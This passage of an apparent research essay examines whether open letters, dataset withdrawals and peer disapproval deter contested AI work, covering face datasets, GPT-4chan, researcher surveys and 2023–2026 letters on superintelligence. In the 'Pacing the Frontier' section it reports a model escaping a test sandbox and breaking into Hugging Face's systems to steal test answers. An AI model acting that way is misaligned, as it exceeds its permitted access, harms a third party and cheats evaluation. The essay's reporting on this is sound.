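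Guenzel and colleagues did revise their abstract's recommendation on hiring. In the March 2025 version they called their measure "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes". In the 2026 version they no longer recommended it for hiring and warned that its growing use in screening raises ethical concerns. They gave no reason for the change. Critics may have persuaded them, a referee may have asked for it, or they may have noticed that the old abstract conflicted with their own paper, in which, according to Gizmodo, they advised against using the technique to screen workers.

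This case suggests that if disapproval drives a method out of one discipline, researchers in another can adopt it, often with better data and more prestige. Economists and finance professors had not agreed to whatever standard the 2020 letter expressed, and their colleagues seem to have treated the study as ordinary research. Counts limited to machine learning would miss such work.

### Face datasets after their withdrawal

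Datasets are easier to trace than ideas because they have names and researchers cite them. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of 100,000 people. DukeMTMC's creators also withdrew that dataset, which consists of video recordings of people on Duke University's campus. Accounts put the withdrawals in April or June. The pressure came from investigations by Harvey and Laplace, who run a project on face datasets, and by the *Financial Times*, rather than from a mass letter. The cases still show what happens after critics get something removed.

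In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced how researchers used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. For comparison they included Labeled Faces in the Wild, which its creators had not withdrawn. They listed each dataset's derivatives, meaning cropped, cleaned or relabelled versions and models already trained on the images. They then used a search service to collect papers that cited a dataset or its derivatives, and found 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 1,393 for DukeMTMC. Because a paper can cite a dataset without using it, Peng read a sample of 946 papers to record which had used the data. The sample included about a fifth of the papers collected for the two withdrawn datasets and 400 for Labeled Faces in the Wild.

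In that fifth of the papers, Peng and colleagues found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, and 73 uses of DukeMTMC. Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 and 365 uses. The real numbers were probably higher, since the researchers kept finding derivatives that were not on their list. But some of the papers must have been under way before the withdrawal, so the 2020 counts understate its effect.

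The data survived mainly because copies were already widespread. MS-Celeb-1M remained on two public archives, five derived datasets still contained its images, and 20 software repositories offered models trained on it. Derived datasets were often more useful than the originals. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown, at least 116 of which used a derived dataset. The most popular derived dataset was a set of cropped images of people for person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person on different cameras.

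The creators also did not tell people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and a creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking ethics rules, but not through any official channel. When Microsoft deleted the website, it also deleted the licence that forbade redistributing the images. A researcher who found a copy in 2020 could honestly have missed that anything was wrong. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes a field that still has no standard procedure for withdrawing datasets, and in which creators often withdraw them without explanation.

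Nobody seems to have repeated Peng and colleagues' count on the same scale. Earlier researchers had found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a new search for the names of withdrawn datasets found no machine learning system that used them. This does not show a decline, because most people who use the MS-Celeb-1M images now do so under another name.

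MS-Celeb-1M is still used under the name MS1MV3, a cleaned version with 5.1 million of the original images. *MSConv* (2025) trained a new face recognition method on MS1MV3 and described the dataset as widely used. In October 2026, seven years after MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Neves, 2026) was still improving MS1MV3 by removing duplicates and mislabelled faces. DukeMTMC is also still used. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) uses it as one of two standard tests because it was one of the two most common in the research under review, and mentions in passing that Duke had retracted it.

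There are also signs of compliance. *Instruct-ReID* (2023) checked its sources and guaranteed that none of its tasks used withdrawn data. Two leading computer vision conferences now caution authors against using retracted datasets, according to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), which attributes the rapid progress of artificial face datasets largely to the problems with real ones. These warnings are probably more effective than takedowns because conferences can reject papers, though they evidently have not reached everyone.

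Even full compliance might have done little for the people in the pictures. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 82,780 of about 93,400 identities in MS1MV3, or 89 percent, as also appearing in WebFace42M, a newer and larger collection that researchers can still get from its official distributor. If the matches are right, most of the people whose photographs Microsoft withdrew are also in the replacement.

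Machine learning is not unusual in this respect. In a random sample of 400 retracted scientific papers in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), 53 percent were cited at least once by work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had only one such citation, however, far fewer than the hundreds of uses a year that Peng and colleagues' sample implies. Scientists can do without a retracted paper more easily than engineers can do without a dataset that everyone else reports results on.

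### 4chan text after GPT-4chan

Hugging Face could block new downloads of GPT-4chan but could not recall copies people already had. No one knows how many survive. People can run a downloaded model on their own computers without citing it or telling anyone.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used the 4chan posts that Kilcher trained on, a collection by Papasavva and colleagues, to test whether developers are right to filter toxic text out of a language model's initial training data. The researchers mixed the posts with filtered web text, keeping the amount of clean text constant and raising the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. They then trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on each mixture.

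Li and colleagues proposed that a model must learn what toxicity is in order to avoid it. A network represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. A model trained on few examples of abuse may represent it in nearly the same direction as something harmless, so suppressing one damages the other. They tested this first on a tiny artificial model, measuring overlap as the largest absolute cosine between one concept's direction and any other's. The overlap fell sharply as the rare concept became more common in the training data.

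The language models behaved similarly. With more 4chan text in their training data, they became more toxic, but simple classifiers could also detect toxicity more accurately from their internal activity. Li and colleagues used those classifiers to steer the models away from toxicity as they generated text. After steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, and the best results came when 4chan made up around 10 percent of the training data. Li and colleagues called this a "definitive" answer to the question of filtering, which is too strong a claim for a study of small models and a single forum.

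This research fits well within the exception that Liang and Reich made in 2022 for training meant to detect or understand toxicity, since Li and colleagues did both. They tested their models on standard collections of prompts rather than on strangers. Their aim goes a little further than Liang and Reich's examples, since a company that followed their advice would train products for the general public on 4chan posts. But Liang and Reich had condemned a deceptive deployment, and their wording doesn't forbid training such products on 4chan posts.

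A tally of "models trained on 4chan since 2022" would therefore count Li and colleagues' work as defying the statement, even though it complies with it. Testing whether the statement deterred anyone would require counting disguised bots on public forums, and any such count would miss the bots that nobody discovered. The Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment used such bots, so the statement did not deter everyone.

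### What the counts leave out

The number of papers published after a letter doesn't show whether the letter had an effect, because we don't know how many would have been published without it. Suppose that 20 papers on a condemned topic appeared in the three years before a letter and 30 in the three years after. If similar topics grew two and a half times over the same period, one would have expected 50 papers, so the letter may have prevented 20 even though the number rose.

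Work may also become harder to find without becoming rarer. Researchers who expect trouble at a leading conference can submit to a small one, sell a product without publishing, or describe their subject differently. Kabir and colleagues wrote of "abnormalities", so a search for "criminality" in titles might miss their paper. Companies are even harder to follow because they need not publish anything that a reviewer could reject. Andrews and colleagues mention one, Faception, whose software supposedly identifies terrorists and bingo players from their faces.

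Publicity can also attract imitators. The user who later trained models on other 4chan boards named the series after Kilcher's model. It is impossible to say whether that person learned of GPT-4chan from Kilcher's video or from the outrage, but a large audience learns from a condemnation that something exists and works well enough to worry experts.

Papers by critics also add to the counts. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) studied the harm to people in such datasets, and used a derived copy of MS-Celeb-1M to make conditions realistic. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (Guest, 2022) attacked a study that had scored the trustworthiness of faces in historical portraits. A search for physiognomy terms would find Guest's paper and might well miss the original study.

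### What a sound before-and-after study would need

A better study would compare the condemned topic with others that nobody condemned. If A is the number of papers on the condemned topic and B the number on the comparison topics, the estimate is

effect = (ln A_after − ln A_before) − (ln B_after − ln B_before)

With the figures above, A grows by a factor of 1.5 and B by 2.5. The effect is ln(1.5/2.5), or about −0.51, which means 40 percent fewer papers than expected. The calculation assumes that the topics would have kept growing at the same rate as each other, so researchers would have to show that the topics had done so for several years beforehand.

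The comparison topic is hard to choose because people who gave up predicting criminality from faces might have moved to a similar topic, such as predicting personality from faces. The letter would then have raised B as well as lowering A, and the estimate would exaggerate the deterrence. A topic such as estimating age from faces would be safer, because it uses similar methods and attracts less suspicion.

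The study would also have to run for years. If a topic normally produces six papers a year and a letter halves that, the first year might bring three. Random variation alone would produce three or fewer about 15 percent of the time, so a single year could not show that the letter had an effect. Over five years, the same decline would mean 15 papers instead of an expected 30, and chance would produce a total that low well under 1 percent of the time. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) excluded papers retracted after 2015 so that each of the rest could be followed for five years. It also excluded mass retractions, which would have outweighed the ordinary ones.

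Researchers would need to search preprints, theses, patents and minor conference proceedings, and to date each paper by submission where possible. Readers who do not know a paper's date should decide whether it belongs to the topic and whether its authors use the method, audit it or attack it. The researchers should also set their rules in advance and test them. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, the team set a pass mark of 28 confirmed citations out of 32 for judging how later papers used retracted ones. It confirmed 24, so it did not report a measurement.

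None of this would separate the effect of the 2020 letter from the effects of that month's protests and large companies' retreat from face recognition, which probably discouraged work on criminality more than work on age. Pooling many condemnations from different years would avoid this problem, if there were enough of them. Interviews with people who abandoned a project would also help, because a count of papers would miss people like the one who told the letter's organisers that their own similar work had been a mistake.

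## What surveys and experiments say about researchers under peer disapproval

Researchers have said in surveys what they disapprove of and what they fear. In 2020, *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition and related subjects. They agreed on very little, although two-thirds of them were from Europe and North America.

Biometric Update reports that 71 percent of respondents thought face recognition studies of vulnerable groups were or might be unethical, while about a quarter accepted such studies if the subjects consented. The 71 percent includes people who only had doubts, so a smaller share would have condemned a study outright. When asked about using photographs in general, 193 respondents (40 percent) thought researchers needed informed consent from the people shown. Nearly 20 percent thought they could use any picture they found online, according to ID Tech Wire, a trade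 news site.

Only about 15 percent of these researchers opposed all research on sensitive traits, so most would probably have found the 2020 letter's demand that publishers refuse every study like the Harrisburg paper too strict. More of them might have opposed research on predicting criminality, however.

Among remedies, a slight majority favoured checking the treatment of human subjects during peer review. Over 40 percent supported more diligence and retractions by journals, and fewer wanted to refuse funding or cooperation. Just under half thought face recognition research should need approval from an ethics board, but far fewer trusted the boards to do this well. These answers describe opinion in 2020, and a single survey can't show whether the letter that June changed anyone's mind.

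### What language researchers thought their colleagues thought

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (the part of AI that deals with human language) in May and June 2022. They asked them whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then to estimate what share of their colleagues would agree. They analysed answers from 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5 percent of those who qualified. The reported percentages exclude the few who declined to take a side.

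One survey statement was that it is unethical to make and "publicly release a system which can easily be used in harmful ways". Of the respondents who took a side, 59 percent agreed (74 percent of women and 53 percent of men). *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of misuse in the same field, takes this result to mean that professionals are responsible for minimising misuse. The result is weak support for that conclusion, because the majority was modest and Michael and colleagues themselves call the question vague.

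Respondents guessed on average that 57 percent would agree, so they knew their field was divided. This may help explain why Liang and Reich, who published their statement while the survey was running, condemned GPT-4chan's deployment but said so little about its release. Comparing answers from before and after Kilcher's video appeared on 3 June could also serve as a crude test of the outcry's effect.

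Another statement was that it is "inherently unethical" to develop systems that predict people's internal psychological characteristics, such as emotions, gender identity or sexual orientation, and 48 percent agreed. Two years earlier, about 15 percent of respondents to *Nature*'s survey had opposed all research on sensitive traits. The surveys differed too much for this gap to show that a norm had hardened after the 2020 letter. *Nature* surveyed different people and let them say that consent would make a study acceptable. Michael and colleagues asked only for agreement or disagreement, and some respondents complained that their answer depended on the trait or the kind of data.

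On other subjects, the respondents badly misjudged their colleagues' views. They guessed that 47 percent believed existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Sixty-seven percent considered most published work in the field to be of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than the respondents had guessed.

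Such mistakes matter because people respond to the disapproval they expect. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic, thinking that colleagues don't value it. A signed letter could correct such a mistake by showing that many people privately share an objection. The guesses about risky releases were accurate, so there was little to correct. A letter can also create a false impression, because it lists only the people who agree with it.

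### Responsibility and the risks of advanced AI

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a much larger survey. They emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, 77 percent of them from people at universities or research organisations. Two-thirds thought that creators of AI systems "should be held responsible" for the systems' effects. This is some support for a professional norm, but the question left open who should hold creators responsible, and how, so people who want courts to award damages and people who want colleagues to sign letters could both have agreed.

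Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The survey did not define the term, but it commonly means that other people can download and modify the models. Many researchers must therefore have favoured both accountability and a form of release that makes misuse hard to prevent. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", roughly in how people use AI rather than in what researchers work on.

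O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what "one thing" worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, while only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. Adding the answers about alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would raise that share to at most 12 percent.

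*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and regard their own finding, that 3 percent put extinction first among their worries, as a corrective. The two results are compatible, because a person can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The share who take the risk seriously is probably more useful for predicting who would sign a letter about extinction than the share who put it first.

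Some researchers may not know the arguments well enough to have a settled view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Of these, 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 percent to directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The 77 percent did not necessarily condemn colleagues who pursue AGI.

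In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing AGI is inevitable weakens the effect of disapproval, because researchers who expect others to do the work anyway have less reason to give it up. But people may also adopt the belief because it excuses what they already want to do, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

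*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the most recent evidence, reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them. Almost all favoured measures to make development more transparent.

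Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, many of whom they found through related papers and workshops or through personal contacts, so 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Seven of the participants worked at frontier labs at the time. Only five of the 25 did not name automated AI research as a top risk, so at least two of the seven lab employees named it while working for companies that were trying to build it. Thinking that a line of work is dangerous evidently doesn't always stop a person from joining an organisation that does it.

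### What psychology professors fear from one another

The best detailed evidence on fear of colleagues comes from psychology. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey from late 2021. Of the 4,603 professors invited, from 133 universities, 470 answered at least part of it. The survey asked about ten conclusions that psychologists had called taboo in interviews, for example that genetic differences explain part of the racial gap in intelligence test scores, or that transgender identity is sometimes the product of social influence.

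Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how reluctant they would feel to share their beliefs about each conclusion openly if it came up in a professional setting such as a conference. The averages ranged from 26 to 50, and individual answers covered the whole scale. For nine of the ten conclusions, those who believed the conclusion were more reluctant to speak. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, which doubters were more reluctant to discuss. A psychologist listening to colleagues at a conference would therefore underestimate how many hold the unpopular view.

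Professors feared informal punishment most. When they rated the risks of stating their views openly, attacks on social media averaged 64, ostracism by peers 55 and insulting labels 53, while being fired averaged only 18. Tenured and untenured professors reported almost exactly the same reluctance to speak, and Clark and colleagues point out that tenure doesn't protect anyone from being shunned.

Yet few respondents wanted to inflict these punishments. When asked about a scholar who proposed a genetic or evolutionary explanation for racial or gender gaps, they rated their support for ostracism at 15 on average and for shaming on social media at 11. Perhaps professors misjudge their colleagues, as the language researchers did. They may also be right to worry about a minority. If 3 percent of a field of 2,000 people would join a campaign against someone, that is 60 colleagues.

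The professors also rated possible reasons for retracting a paper, and their feelings toward colleagues who start petitions or social media campaigns for retraction.

| Reason | As grounds for retraction (0 = never legitimate, 100 = always) | Attitude to petitioners (0 = contempt, 100 = admiration) |
|---|---|---|
| Data fraud | 99 | 71 |
| Analytic or research error | 91 | 46 |
| No ethics approval | 80 | Not asked |
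| Moral concerns about the conclusions | 30 | 26 |

This ranking resembles editors' decisions in the disputes over face studies, where missing ethics approval led to a retraction but the danger of the conclusions did not. It also suggests that starting a petition on moral grounds can damage the petitioner's reputation. Women, younger professors and those further to the left were less contemptuous of such petitioners, but even women's average rating was only 33.

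Clark and colleagues measured reluctance to speak, which is different from giving up research. A professor who would keep quiet about a topic at a conference may still study it and publish the results, and one who discusses it freely may never work on it for fear of the reviewers. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and people who censor themselves may have been especially likely to decline. The findings may also not apply to machine learning. The people who condemned GPT-4chan, for instance, objected to what Kilcher did with a program, not to a claim about the world.

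### What an experiment would add

None of these surveys randomly assigned anyone to read a condemnation, so they can't show how a letter affects its readers. A fairly simple experiment could show this. Experimenters would describe a project to machine learning researchers, show a randomly chosen half of them either a signed letter against similar work or accurate figures on what their colleagues think, and then ask everyone whether they would work on the project. Comparing those who saw the letter with those who saw the figures would help show whether the names matter or only the information about how many people object.

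Suppose 30 percent of participants who were not shown the letter would take on the project, compared with 20 percent of those who were. An experiment would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited about seven times as many people as the two groups would need together. Participants lose nothing by turning down an imaginary project, so recording whether they agreed to review a real paper on the topic, or asked for access to a real dataset, would be more informative.

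### The chilling effect and the case for self-regulation

Critics of public condemnation say it frightens researchers away from legitimate questions and punishes people without a fair procedure. In a proper misconduct inquiry, investigators state a charge, examine evidence, hear the accused and allow an appeal. People can sign a letter without having read the work or heard from its author, and no one decides when the author has been punished enough. In *Nature*'s article on its survey, Anil Jain, a leading biometrics researcher, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange".

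Defenders of condemnation can reply that professions have always set standards for their members, partly because outsiders can't judge the work and laws arrive late. The main professional body for computing tells its members to consider whether the results of their work will be used in socially responsible ways, and such a code means little if colleagues may not object when someone ignores it. Signing a letter is also free speech. The signers can't fire anyone or retract a paper, and those who can are still free to investigate and hear the author first. The people a paper or experiment may harm usually get no hearing.

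The survey of psychologists weakens one part of this reply. Signers may have no formal power, but the professors feared ostracism and public attacks much more than dismissal, so a letter can punish someone even if no one with formal power acts. Formal action also happens. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) cites a national survey of American faculty in which 4 to 11 percent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. In the same survey, 6 to 36 percent supported condemning or investigating peers who make controversial claims. In surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada, 9 to 25 percent of academics and 43 percent of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings.

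These figures are good evidence that disapproval silences people, and weaker evidence that it stops research. Some of the silenced beliefs may be false, so the silence may not always be a loss. But when people with one view keep quiet more than people with the other, the field becomes worse at finding out which view is right, and any scientific consensus that signers cite may partly reflect that silence.

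Researchers support self-regulation more when it concerns conduct than when it concerns findings. The psychologists thought that a missing ethics approval usually justified retraction, but about 75 percent thought that social scientific findings should never be suppressed, or only if there was evidence that nothing else could prevent the harm. A letter condemning researchers for deceiving strangers or using their photographs without consent is therefore easier to defend to colleagues than one condemning a finding. The 2020 letter falls between these cases because software that supposedly detects criminals involves a scientific claim and is also a tool that the police could buy.

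Signers can also address some of the due process complaint themselves by asking a gatekeeper to investigate instead of announcing a verdict, quoting the work they object to, publishing the author's reply alongside the letter, and condemning an act without judging the person. These steps would not protect the critics, who can also be frightened into silence, as the hateful messages to Oakden-Rayner showed.

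## Open letters against superintelligence work and frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Critics of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, have a less specific target than the people who objected to the Harrisburg manuscript or the downloadable GPT-4chan model. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, but nobody has yet, so most letters against it have been general appeals. Of the seven texts and complaints in this table, three concern a named model or company, and one of those three was a handful of individual posts with no joint text.

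| Date | Text | Kind | Who signed | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | General appeal | Over 30,000 people, including Bengio and Musk | Pause training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | No major lab announced a pause |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | General appeal | Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of three labs | Make extinction risk a global priority | The labs carried on; governments paid more attention |
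| July 2025 | Posts about Grok 4 | Criticism of a named model | A few researchers at rival labs | Publish safety tests | xAI published a report in August |
| August 2025 | Letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Condemnation of a named company's conduct | 60 UK parliamentarians | Report on safety promptly | The missing report had appeared in April |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | General appeal | 134,015 people by June 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | No known prohibition |
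| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | General appeal | Over 1,100 AI company employees | US support for tools to control the pace of AI research | No known US commitment |
| November 2026 | The MisAnthropic Statement | Condemnation of a named company | About 90 listed signers | "Reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power | Anthropic's share sale went ahead |

### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. They wanted the labs to use the time to develop shared protocols that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". At first the organisers put names online without checking them, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, briefly appeared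 on the list although he had not signed.

Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers the letter cited. Its first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of large language models. The four replied within days through DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. They supported a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for machine-made content, but thought hype about "powerful digital minds" distracted from harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Gebru had signed the 2020 letter against the Harrisburg paper, so she had no general objection to condemning research.

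Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to make existing dangers worse. She evidently did not dismiss talk of extinction, because two months later she signed a statement about it.

Other people wanted a pause but refused to sign. Some did not believe that anyone could devise such protocols in six months, and didn't want to endorse that claim publicly. Others feared that only OpenAI, which was then clearly ahead, would really have to stop, and that its competitors would use the time to catch up.

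Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next family of models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and did not credit it with changing his plans. Musk had incorporated xAI shortly before he signed. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute conceded in its *Statement* on Anthropic's warnings that the letter "was not heeded".

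In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" like pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the risk seriously. A list of names was a sensible way to do this, since language researchers had badly misjudged some of their colleagues' opinions. But the company heads could sign it without changing anything they were doing.

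The British government held a summit on AI safety that November. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, so the statement can at most have strengthened an existing interest.

### Missing safety reports for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two complaints in 2025 were much closer to the earlier disputes over papers and models because the critics named a product and said what was missing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and other companies had promised to report publicly on the abilities and risks of their most advanced models.

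xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. A day earlier, the version of Grok that answers people on X had been praising Hitler. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that xAI had handled safety in a "completely irresponsible" way. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless", while granting that his own company, OpenAI and Google had problems with their releases too. Both worked for competitors, and Barak said that he had hesitated to comment for that reason. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was then advising xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not see the results.

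xAI published a report, or "model card", on 20 August, six weeks after the release. It published one for its next model, Grok 4 Fast, at launch in September. The criticism may well have helped, since it was public, specific and cheap to satisfy. There is another plausible cause, though. European Union rules for makers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to the safety chapter of the code of practice that accompanies them. Nor did better paperwork prevent the flood of sexual images that Grok produced the following January.

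At the end of August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and *Time* reported it. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March, then published a six-page model card 22 days later and a fuller report after 34 days. The parliamentarians wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the governments and outside groups that test its models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

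The missing report had already been public for four months when the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have prompted it. The parliamentarians could still influence Google's next release. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day the model launched that November. But it had done the same for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August, four weeks before the letter, so its practice had already begun to improve. Journalists and researchers had been complaining since the spring, and their complaints are a more likely cause than the letter.

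### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The institute's website listed 134,015 signatures in June 2026, about four times as many as the pause letter had attracted. The signers include Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist.

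Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, did not sign this one, presumably because a prohibition would have stopped their work. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree or how to measure public support. The prohibition would also be hard to enforce, because companies train a series of increasingly capable models rather than running a separate superintelligence project that an inspector could find.

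The 134,015 signatures also differ in kind from the 360 on the GPT-4chan statement, because most come from members of the public with no professional standing among AI researchers. In March 2026, the institute reached even further outside the field with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), an appeal to keep humans in charge of AI. The endorsing organisations include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. This coalition may influence legislators, but an engineer at a frontier lab is unlikely to feel that it speaks for the profession.

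### Pacing the Frontier

People inside the labs wrote the next letter. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic had reported in a company post that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). They thought the trend was leading toward recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one. Several news outlets described the post as a call for a pause, but in the passage Futurism quoted, they wrote only that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development.

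In July OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that had blocked GPT-4chan, to steal the test's answers. About a week later, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. They argued that AI research by AI could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They wanted a way to slow development in case the world needs it. Zhang Jing (2026), reporting for the Chinese news site The Paper, counted 1,178 signers and pointed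 out that they did not ask anyone to slow down.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, has 1,134 entries. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, together 98 percent of the total. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by November, so roughly one in ten had signed. Many signers held senior positions, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan; and the Anthropic co-founders Clark, Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan.

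Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, withheld their names. That is surprising, because the request was mild and several of their own bosses had endorsed it. Perhaps they feared trouble with their employers or didn't want strangers writing to them.

The people who signed this letter lead the work they are worried about, and they did not accuse anyone, including themselves, of doing wrong. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help people agree that some coordination might be necessary. He hoped the labs would start designing it voluntarily, before the government stepped in.

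Huxiu's writer raised the suspicion that large companies welcome regulation because smaller competitors can't afford to comply with it. That worry is reasonable when applied to licences and compulsory tests, but less so when applied to a request for research into ways of slowing everyone down. The writer also noted that people signed as individuals and that no company had organised the letter as part of its lobbying.

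On the day the letter appeared, Altman said in a podcast that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In the same conversation, he discussed plans to add a gigawatt of computing infrastructure every week. On 6 September, Pachocki urged the industry to slow down, according to SiliconANGLE. Fortune (2026) reported that he still hoped more powerful models would work out how to make their successors safe. As of early December, the US government does not seem to have publicly promised to support the effort.

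### A resignation and a call to leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He left the AI industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026) wrote in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because the company believed it was the only responsible lab.

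*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet. Hubinger, who kept his job, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He and Coxon knew what goes on inside a lab, which most signers of open letters can only guess at. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) called their warnings vague and impossible to validate, but considered it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does.

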